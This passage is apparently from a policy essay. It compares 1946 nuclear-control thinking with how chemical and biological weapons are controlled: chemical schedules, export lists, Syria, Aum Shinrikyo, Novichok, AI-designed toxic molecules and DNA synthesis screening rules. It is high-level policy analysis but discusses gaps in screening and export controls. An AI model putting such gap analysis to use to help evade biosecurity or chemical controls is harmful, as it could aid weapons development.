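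Refusals and monitoring therefore give only temporary protection, as secrecy did for the United States after 1945. They cannot remove information already published in journals, but they can make it harder to get patient, expert help in using it. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this protection will last, which depends mostly on how quickly open models improve and what their developers choose to release.

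Developers also restrict nuclear information, but they need the government's help because much of what they would have to block is secret. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones. Someone who got past the classifier would still need fissile material to build a weapon.

Herzog and colleagues see a similar division of knowledge in both fields. AI companies may be first to notice a dangerous capability, but they need weapons experts to judge how serious it is. In April 2026, more than a hundred people from both groups and from governments and universities met at Asilomar in California. Herzog and colleagues want a permanent forum where AI developers and security experts decide together which capabilities to limit, because companies have often been reluctant to restrict models that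 make them money.

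## Chemical weapons: controlling listed chemicals

The consultants could accept that atomic secrets would leak because a government that knew them all would still need uranium. Chemists have known how to make chemical weapons since the First World War, and AI may now bring that knowledge to more people. Preventing chemical weapons therefore depends even more on controlling materials than preventing atomic bombs did, but no single material is as essential to chemical weapons as uranium is to the bomb.

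### Ordinary ingredients

Poisons belong to many unrelated chemical families and share no common element. Chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres in 1915, is itself an element, and factories make tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics, medicines and clean water. Nerve agents, which disrupt the signals that control breathing, contain phosphorus, but mines produce more than 200 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year, mostly for fertiliser. This is very close to the case the consultants feared, in which a weapon could be made from clay.

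Chemical weapons are also hard to detect by quantity, because the amounts are small compared with industrial output. All the chemical weapons that governments have declared under the present treaty came to about 72,000 tonnes, and the world makes more chlorine than that in a day. They should still be easier to notice than biological weapons, because a chemical does not multiply in its victims as a germ does, so an army needs tonnes of it, though a terrorist group needs far less.

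There is also no clear line between safe and dangerous work. The German chemist Fritz Haber helped invent the process behind modern fertiliser and then led the development of chlorine as a weapon (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). Another German chemist found the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for insecticides. The review *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* links virtually every known group of chemical warfare agents to medicine, directly or indirectly.

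Governments have exploited this overlap and been misled by it. Iraq ran its chemical weapons programme in the 1980s through the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, citing a soil sample that it said contained a precursor (an ingredient) of a nerve agent. The US government never produced convincing public evidence that the factory had made the precursor.

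A chemical counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority would have had to own much of the world's chemical industry, which no government has seriously proposed. The fifth premise is also weaker for chemical weapons, because a plant that makes them needs no huge buildings or unusual supply of electricity, and many ordinary chemical plants are designed to switch from one product to another.

### A ban that depends on purpose

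Governments chose a rule based on intended use, which the consultants had tried to avoid. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and policing. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

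Chlorine shows why the negotiators wanted the general-purpose criterion, which makes a chemical's legality depend on its intended use. They could not ban chlorine outright because waterworks use it, but a treaty that banned only substances with no peaceful use would have left armies free to fill bombs with it. The criterion prohibits that use, and it also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

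The consultants distrusted rules like this because inspectors would have to judge motives. The Convention makes the judgement a little easier by also requiring that the types and quantities of a chemical fit the stated purpose. An inspector who finds a laboratory holding tonnes of a chemical it uses by the gram does not need to judge its motives. But the test works poorly for a chemical with a large market, since a factory may have a legitimate reason to hold thousands of tonnes.

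Limits based on purpose can also be hard to enforce when the facts are fairly clear. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. By October 2025 Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches of the Convention since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Many of the reports concerned riot-control agents. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

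### Three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system relies mainly on lists of chemicals. An annex sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely civilian industry uses them. Member states declare their plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, and it sends inspectors to check the declarations.

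| | Civilian use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | No more than one tonne per country, made in a few small declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Some, in moderate amounts | Plants declared above limits of 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; almost no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Large | Plants declared above 30 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Very large | Larger plants declared in outline, with some open to inspection |

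Schedule 1 follows the reasoning of 1946 most closely. Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for these chemicals, so any plant that makes them without being a permitted facility breaks the rules, whatever its owner intends. Unlike in the 1946 plan, national governments run the permitted facilities. Chemicals further down the table have more civilian uses and looser controls. A Schedule 3 plant is lawful, and inspectors can only check that its output matches its declaration and that it shows no sign of making Schedule 1 chemicals. The consultants thought that inspectors of national uranium plants would fail at much the same task.

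*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA. The OPCW's routine inspections cover only what states declare, as the IAEA's did in Iraq before 1991. To check anything else, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No government asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one publicly accuses another and risks finding nothing, which is the political difficulty the consultants predicted. The OPCW's own staff cannot start an investigation, as the director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

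### The Australia Group's lists

Export controls came before the Convention. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought together a group of supplier countries to stop such sales. The Australia Group's members now include 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. They require export licences for more than 80 precursors, including some not on the Convention's schedules, and for certain chemical plant equipment and biological materials.

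The group works by informal agreement, and each government decides on its own licences. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Members also apply a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence even for unlisted goods if exporters know, or their government tells them, that the buyer may want the goods for a weapon. So the export controls also use both kinds of rule, with lists for routine business and a test of intent for unlisted goods. They work best when a cautious supplier is selling to a buyer abroad, and do little to stop a buyer who can get the chemicals at home.

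### Declared stockpiles and Syria

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons under the Convention. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, which the director-general called "a great success" in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). Nothing comparable has happened with nuclear weapons. The destruction of the chemical weapons was fairly easy to verify because inspectors watched it, but they could only do this for weapons they knew about.

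Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships took abroad for destruction, and said its chemical weapons had been at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). OPCW staff found gaps in the declaration and questioned officials about them for a decade, while Syria kept amending the declaration. Investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine several times. In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote.

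The rest came to light only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors to look. In May 2026 Syrian teams working with the OPCW found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria later found another production facility, and a chemical used to make nerve agents that inspectors had not known was there (Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026)). By late November the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

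The fifth premise holds up about as well for chemical weapons as it did for nuclear weapons. Everyone knew that Syria had a chemical weapons programme, but Syria, the most closely examined member of the Convention, hid weapons for more than eleven years from inspectors who strongly suspected that it had some. Bombs and drums of chemicals are easier to move and store than an enrichment plant.

### Aum Shinrikyo's front companies

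Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had looked for uranium in Australia, got much further with chemical weapons. It recruited science graduates, set up companies that bought chemicals and equipment as any other firm would, and built a plant intended to make sarin by the tonne. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and on 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands.

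Each of the cult's purchases looked like normal trade, but fumes gave the cult away. Neighbours complained about the smell in the summer of 1994, and that autumn a police laboratory found sarin residue in soil near the compound. A newspaper published the finding on New Year's Day. The cult then stopped production and disguised the plant. The police were still preparing a raid when the cult attacked Tokyo.

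The Convention was not yet in force, and Japanese law did not forbid a private group to make sarin. Parliament passed a ban the next month. Today the Convention requires every member to make it a crime to produce chemical weapons, so police with the same soil sample would have clear grounds to act. The schedules would have helped less, because their declaration limits suit military programmes and large factories, and some are far above the amount a terrorist group would need.

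Aum also shows how difficult production is. The cult had money, trained chemists, its own buildings and a recipe for a weapon that governments had made for decades, yet the big plant never worked properly. Members hurriedly made the sarin for the subway attack in a laboratory, and it was impure. The attack would probably have killed many more people if they had done the work well.

### The Novichok agents

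Soviet chemists developed a new group of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, from the 1970s onwards. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* describes them as designed to avoid matching listed compounds. This can only be part of the explanation, because the work began well before negotiators had finished the lists. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, a few months before the Convention opened for signature, but the schedules still left the new agents out.

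The agents stayed off the list for 27 years. Governments that knew about them were reluctant to discuss them, partly because adding a chemical to a public list reveals to everyone that it works. Secrecy here conflicts with the control of materials, because inspectors and customs officers can look for a substance only if they know what it is. Uranium did not pose this problem. It was on every control list from the start, and naming it revealed nothing.

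In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded container. In November 2019 members of the Convention agreed to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules, and the additions took effect in June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and laboratories working for the OPCW identified a close relative of the newly listed agents that was not itself on the list.

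The poisoning of Navalny was still a use of a chemical weapon, because the general-purpose criterion bans toxic chemicals by purpose, whether or not the schedules list them. The legal ban therefore covered Novichok agents all along, which made it possible to condemn the attacks. But until 2020 no state had to declare a plant that made these agents, so the schedules provided no warning of the attacks.

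### Substitution in the drug trade

The illegal drug trade provides far more examples of how producers respond when governments control listed chemicals. The UN drug convention of 1988 put 12 precursors under international control. Governments added 11 more over the next quarter of a century, then another 28 between 2014 and 2024, bringing the total to 51.

Listing sped up because traffickers had changed their methods. When controls made an established ingredient hard to get, suppliers offered an unlisted chemical that a drug maker could easily turn into that ingredient. Once governments listed the substitute, another replaced it in the seizure statistics. The International Narcotics Control Board, the UN body that monitors the trade, calls these chemicals "designer precursors", and many have no legitimate use. In March 2024 governments tried to get ahead of the traffickers by listing 18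 chemicals at once, including whole groups of closely related ones.

Finished drugs follow the same pattern. By 2023 the UN drugs office had counted more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances, several times the number of drugs under international control. *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs*, a review of synthetic opioids, reports that the United States has had some success since 2018 in controlling all close relatives of fentanyl as one class. Critics object that this hampers legitimate research. The Convention's schedules already define several nerve agents as families, which include many molecules that nobody has made. Defining a family more broadly covers more substitutes, but also more medicines and pesticides.

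The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for weapons. Drug makers have millions of customers and can lose shipments and try again, while few groups want chemical weapons and fewer still could test a new route. As the consultants would have recognised, any large order for a designer precursor with no lawful use is also suspicious in itself, provided that somebody identifies the chemical.

### Forty thousand molecules

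In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how its work could be misused. The company used AI to design medicines, and its software normally screened out molecules that looked poisonous. As an experiment, its researchers set the software to select for them instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known nerve agents, which had not been in the training data, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

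The researchers published the result in 2022 as a warning, without the operational details, and briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, points out that they had shown how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the molecules it proposed were toxic. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and even a toxic molecule may be useless as a weapon, for example because it breaks down too quickly.

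Brackmann and colleagues add that the new molecules would still legally be chemical weapons if anyone used them as weapons, and that making a traditional agent by a known method is easier than working out how to make a new one. They had no reason to play down the experiment, as their institutions organise the conference and one of them had co-written the 2022 article. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* supports the point about novelty, concluding that the Novichok agents brought no apparent progress over older nerve agents, so whoever used them gained mainly by being harder to detect and trace.

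New molecules are therefore a bigger problem for the schedules than for the ban by purpose. Declarations, export licences and routine inspections all start from a list, and so do many of the reference libraries that laboratories use to identify a sample. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by 15 experts, thousands of possible relatives of the known agents might be as lethal but fall outside present controls. The ban by purpose would cover all of them. But the clearest proof of a chemical's purpose is often an attack, so a rule about intent seldom gives the signal the consultants wanted, one early enough for other nations to act.

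The OPCW's advisers want it to use the same kind of software defensively, to find dangerous chemicals related to known agents, and unlisted routes to them, before somebody else does. The results would raise the Novichok problem again, because publishing a list of gaps in the schedules would help people who want to make chemical weapons. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* explores another proposal, which is to make the data used to train chemistry models less useful for designing poisons. This might protect data that companies have not yet released, but the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment used public data, and nobody can recall the copies already made.

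### Making the substance

The main obstacle to chemical weapons has always been making and using them, rather than designing a toxic molecule, as Aum's failures with an old and well-documented one show. The OPCW's advisers write that making highly toxic chemicals illicitly has historically required experience in troubleshooting and scaling up production, as well as precursors, special equipment and suppliers. The maker also has to survive the work, keep the product stable and find a way to spread it.

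AI that plans how to make a molecule is more worrying than AI that invents one, because it helps with a step that used to need an experienced chemist. Retrosynthesis software works backwards from a target to simpler ingredients. In principle, it could propose a route that avoids every listed precursor, creating the same substitution problem that drug controls face. Strieth-Kalthoff, Szymkuć and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthetic Planning Needs Both Data and Expert Knowledge*, found that planners trained only on past reactions had stopped improving and did worse than those that also used chemists' knowledge. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have narrowed. But a plan still has to work in a real vessel, with impurities, and there is little public evidence on how much AI helps beginners with practical chemistry.

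The OPCW's advisers conclude that planning software can lower the technical barrier, and warn that some suppliers do little or nothing to check who is using it. They recommend that the OPCW keep a list of these suppliers and work with its members to identify signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. These would be a new kind of danger signal, and the OPCW would depend on private companies to notice them because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

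Automation could eventually weaken the practical barrier as well. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment in the company's building. The OPCW report cites a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. A customer may never buy a precursor or touch any equipment, so authorities who watch only purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the work. But the company running the laboratory knows what it is being asked to make, whereas the firms that sold ordinary chemicals to Aum's front companies did not know what their customers would make with them. The advisers suggest that these companies verify their customers and look for suspicious requests.

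## Biological weapons: synthetic DNA as the material to control

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or the poisons that living things make. The 1946 argument applies to them only if there is an equivalent of uranium, a material that every weapon-maker needs and only a few places can supply. The main candidates are stocks of dangerous microbes, laboratory equipment, and synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a written genetic sequence. American policy now concentrates on synthetic DNA, and other governments are moving the same way.

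### Stocks of dangerous microbes

Most biological weapons need a pathogen, a microbe that causes disease, but an authority that owned every collection of pathogens in the world would not control the ones that also live in nature. Anthrax bacteria can survive for decades in soil and still kill livestock on several continents, and plague circulates among wild rodents. A few pathogens are scarce enough to suit the consultants' plan. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, are allowed to keep the virus.

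Governments were late to start guarding pathogen collections. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by post from a commercial one. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress then ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and later on possession. American laboratories that hold listed pathogens must now register, and their staff must pass a security check.

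These controls make pathogens harder to get. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, but it had only a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Controls on stocks are much less useful against people who work with pathogens legally. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who handled anthrax for his job, but he died before any trial.

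### Laboratory equipment

Growing microbes takes tanks, safety cabinets and growth medium, which feeds them. Vaccine makers and hospitals use all of these, and breweries use similar tanks. The Australia Group's export lists cover some of the larger equipment.

Supplies can still reveal a big programme. In 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, although its hospitals used well under a tonne a year. Iraq admitted that summer that it had made biological weapons. It had claimed that its main factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed. The inspectors could investigate because Iraq had lost a war, and they learned of the weapons several years after the factory had started work. A small group would need far less medium, and hobbyists already mix their own.

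In 2009 two Princeton researchers compared how biology and nuclear power could be controlled. Nuclear programmes depend on enrichment or separation plants, which the IAEA can fit with instruments. At one Chinese enrichment plant, IAEA equipment continuously measured the flow of uranium and its enrichment. Biology relies on skilled people using common tools, and some of its materials are renewable because bacteria produce them. The researchers found no comparable bottleneck to monitor in biology and concluded that most nuclear controls would not transfer.

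Some scholars object to the search for a bottleneck, calling it "artefact-centric" because it concentrates on objects and neglects the people, skills and organisations that turn them into weapons. The history partly supports them. Aum had money, equipment and microbes, and still failed. Every object in Ivins's laboratory was there lawfully. But their objection favours relying on the scarcity of skill, and it weakens if AI systems make expert help easier to get. The consultants turned to materials in 1946 because they expected knowledge to spread.

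### Why policy settled on DNA

DNA carries genetic instructions in a chain of nucleotides, chemical units of four kinds that biologists write as letters. A virus is little more than a chain of DNA, or of a related molecule called RNA, in a protein shell. Chemists can make both molecules, and the chain in a virus can be short. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome.

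In 2002 scientists built the poliovirus from its published sequence, without a natural sample. The material cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In 2005 another group recreated the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Locking up samples therefore no longer fully protects against a virus, even one that has disappeared from nature.

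Genetic sequences are information, and nobody can withdraw the many that are already free online. DNA suppliers turn this information into physical material. They are a good place to apply controls because they can refuse to make a sequence even when it is public.

The idea of controlling DNA suppliers is almost twenty years old. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American research consortium, describes a 2007 study that proposed three places to intervene: commercial suppliers, owners of DNA-making machines, and the researchers who use the product. More recently, the specialists who wrote IFP's field guide worked with partners to assess more than 200 possible intervention points, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They gave three reasons for preferring DNA:

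- Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic needs synthetic DNA, whereas many other supplies matter only for one type of pathogen.
- An order for DNA reveals more about its purpose than an order for laboratory dishes does. The supplier can tell whether the customer wants part of smallpox or the gene for a glowing protein.
- Long, accurate strands are hard to make. About 200 companies in the world sell strands as long as a gene, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

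The specialists work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security projects, so they are not neutral judges. They also named live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint, because someone who has a sample does not need to build the pathogen. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restated the case for DNA in November and also promised work on securing biotechnology more broadly.

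Synthetic DNA only partly fits the consultants' second premise, that one indispensable material comes from limited places. The laws of physics make uranium indispensable, while synthetic DNA is only the most convenient way to do several things. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. No invention could have created another element like uranium, but few companies make long strands of DNA because the work is difficult, and better machines could make it easy. Five times as many companies may already make short strands.

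The third premise, that people can tell dangerous activities from safe ones, holds better for DNA than for uranium in one respect. A genetic sequence gives some evidence of its intended use, while uranium ore looks the same whether it is going to a power station or a bomb factory. That evidence is incomplete, because scientists who study a dangerous virus or develop vaccines against it need parts of the same sequence as someone who wants to spread it.

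### Material that reproduces

Nuclear safeguards depend on the fact that a bomb takes kilograms of material, and a kilogram of stolen uranium stays a kilogram.

A common gut bacterium can divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so a single cell could have more than a billion descendants after ten hours. No accounting system could set a "significant quantity" for microbes, because one missing tube might be enough to start a large stock. A contagious pathogen also multiplies in its victims, so the harm from one release does not depend on how much somebody made.

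Mistakes are also more serious because viruses reproduce. If the Authority had lost track of 1% of its uranium, it would still have controlled the other 99%, and the thief would have had to steal again to make more bombs. If a DNA supplier fills one wrong order and the customer has the skill to build a live virus from it, the customer can grow more without ordering again. Controls on DNA can reduce the number of people who build a live virus, but they cannot limit what those people do afterwards.

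The fifth premise, that a secret programme is too large to hide, fails badly in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, as the chemical treaty does, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

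That was the largest biological weapons programme in history. A small group would need only a few rooms, which could look like any of the thousands of university and company laboratories. Outsiders are unlikely to notice such a group from its buildings or electricity use, so its purchases may be their only warning.

### How a supplier checks an order

Synthesis screening is the name for checking orders and customers before making DNA. The details vary, but it usually works like this:

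1. A customer sends the supplier the sequence it wants, usually through a website.
2. Software compares the sequence with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is, using such things as employer, publications and sanctions lists. If the software has flagged the order, the supplier also has to find out why the customer needs it. There may be a good reason. American government scientists built a synthetic Ebola virus to test treatments faster.
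4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, reports anything suspicious to the authorities, and keeps a record so that investigators can trace the DNA later.

The sequence check is cheap, and free software can do it. The customer check costs more because someone has to research the customer. IFP cites a study in which AI reduced the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

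In 2009 the leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to screen orders voluntarily. By 2017 its members were checking orders longer than 200 DNA letters (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*). Other suppliers did not have to screen orders, and those that didn't could charge less. In 2025 Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions. Many companies saw little reason to spend money on prevention, partly because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

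The US government first used its research grants to change this in 2024. It told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers, kept records, reported suspicious orders and protected their computer systems. Suppliers only had to declare that they did these things, according to a guide for them by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). IFP reported that unpublished tests later found that some companies that claimed to screen did it poorly.

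### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 rules with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. It came 15 months after the deadline set by executive order. The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The Department of Health and Human Services, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative,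 lists the requirements for suppliers. They must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The largest change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier will check the screening. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for recognising them. It will also test screening services and suppliers with trial orders. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

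An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud in federal spending.

In a small way, this follows the consultants' fourth premise, that a rule is easier to enforce if it applies to an operation regardless of motive. A funded laboratory that buys from an uncertified supplier breaks the policy even if the DNA is harmless, and an auditor can detect the breach from an invoice. But the policy does not make the same purchase illegal for a private buyer, so such a purchase is not the general danger signal that an unauthorised uranium mine would have been.

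The policy still covers a large part of American biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated in late 2024 that about 75% of life sciences research was federally funded. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can buy elsewhere. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but does not require it.

### Objections and replies

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what three American scientists told *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2007 study, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

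Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and said it would make misuse harder. He objected that some important terms are vague, that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap, and that the rules cover only federally funded researchers. He hopes that suppliers who have to screen some customers will screen everyone, and he expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

Screening software partly addresses the objection about length. The new minimum is a quarter of the one the industry used in 2017, and SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped found, can check strands of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. But shorter strands contain less evidence of their purpose, so a lower minimum would require more companies to check orders that are harder to judge. Record-keeping helps investigators trace orders that the first check missed.

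Gronvall sees limits to what any control on synthetic DNA can do. The policy applies only in the United States and doesn't address other ways of making a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would also put more money into vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Few supporters of screening would disagree. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, calls screening critical but wants it to be one of several layers of defence. IFP's specialists describe it as a way to gain time until better vaccines and protective equipment are ready. Gaining time was also the most that secrecy achieved for the bomb.

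Their reply on the geographical limit is stronger. They spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, likewise suggests that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. These incentives can work only on companies that want American customers.

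The Sentinel Bio specialists dispute the more general objection that one careless supplier would make all the others' screening useless. In their model, an attacker may give up before ordering, may reach a supplier that does not screen, or may be reported after a failed attempt and arrested. Screening by 10 or 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing in the model, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60% screen. The specialists set a target of more than 80% by 2030.

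Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders, that their checks catch 90% of dangerous ones, and that an attacker picks a supplier at random. Screening would then stop 72% of dangerous orders and let 28% through. That is much better than no screening, but still poor if a single success could start a pandemic, so the model relies on deterring attackers and catching those who fail. The specialists compare this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that reduced car theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. But even a small chance of arrest adds up for a professional thief, who takes the risk every week, while someone planning a single attack might accept it.

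Deterrence also works better if attackers do not know which companies screen, so IFP's guide argued in June against publishing lists of those that do. The government chose a public list five months later, presumably because thousands of laboratories have to know where they may buy. Screening every order from every customer would largely remove this conflict, since a list would then reveal fewer suppliers that do not screen.

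### Benchtop synthesizers

Controls on suppliers would matter less if laboratories could make all their own DNA. Benchtop synthesizers already make short strands, and in December 2024 the best could reach 120 nucleotides, according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024). Strands that short were little help to someone who wanted a whole viral genome, and one such machine cost $292,000.

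Professional forecasters gave a median date of September 2028 for a machine that could make DNA strands of 5,000 nucleotides, and July 2030 for one that could make strands of 10,000. Their median forecast was that only 54 of the 5,000-nucleotide machines would be sold worldwide by 2030. Many laboratories may never find a machine worth buying, because existing suppliers already sell DNA at close to cost and can adopt the same improvements.

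If DNA synthesizers become cheap, synthesis could move from a limited number of commercial sites into ordinary buildings. That would make DNA harder to control, much as the gas centrifuge made enrichment plants harder to detect. Export controls cover synthesizers designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 nucleotides, but not sales within a country.

Synthesizers are easier to control than centrifuges in one respect, because most laboratories buy them from a manufacturer, which can build in a check. A government that builds its own centrifuges will not fit them with a device that reports it to the IAEA. The Princeton researchers proposed built-in checks for synthesizers in 2009, and American government guidance later recommended that manufacturers check both sequences and customers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring any machine that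 a federally funded laboratory buys to refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Gronvall objects that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. Today's old machines can do little, so the gap is small for now. The gap would be far more serious if governments waited until thousands of laboratories owned machines that could make whole genes. According to IFP's June 2026 guide, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing the machines.

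### Rules for everyone else

Only legislation can reach private buyers and their suppliers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federal grants. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The current bills will lapse then if Congress has not passed them.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy | Law that NTI proposes |
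|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases or sales it covers | Purchases by federally funded researchers | Purchases by federally funded researchers | All sales by suppliers, resellers and machine makers to American and foreign customers |
| Who vouches for the screening | The supplier | NIST | NIST, under binding rules from the Commerce Department |
| How often the government reviews the rules | No fixed interval in NTI's account | At least every four years | Every two years |

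A law would also be harder to reverse, since any later president can change an executive policy.

On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, security experts and technology executives asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins. The letter, printed in the trade magazine *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls the evidence on present AI risks "genuinely mixed" but says that knowledge barriers may erode. It adds, correctly, that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, since scientists were making that case long before chatbots existed. AI companies can easily support the request because the duty would fall on DNA suppliers. Major American suppliers also want such a law, since their competitors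 would face the same costs.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would mostly loosen regulation but includes DNA screening as a security measure. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since made mandatory screening a priority. New Zealand has introduced legislation. A British study that IFP cites estimated that mandatory screening would save society £3.50 for every £1 it cost. That estimate must depend heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and nobody can measure either.

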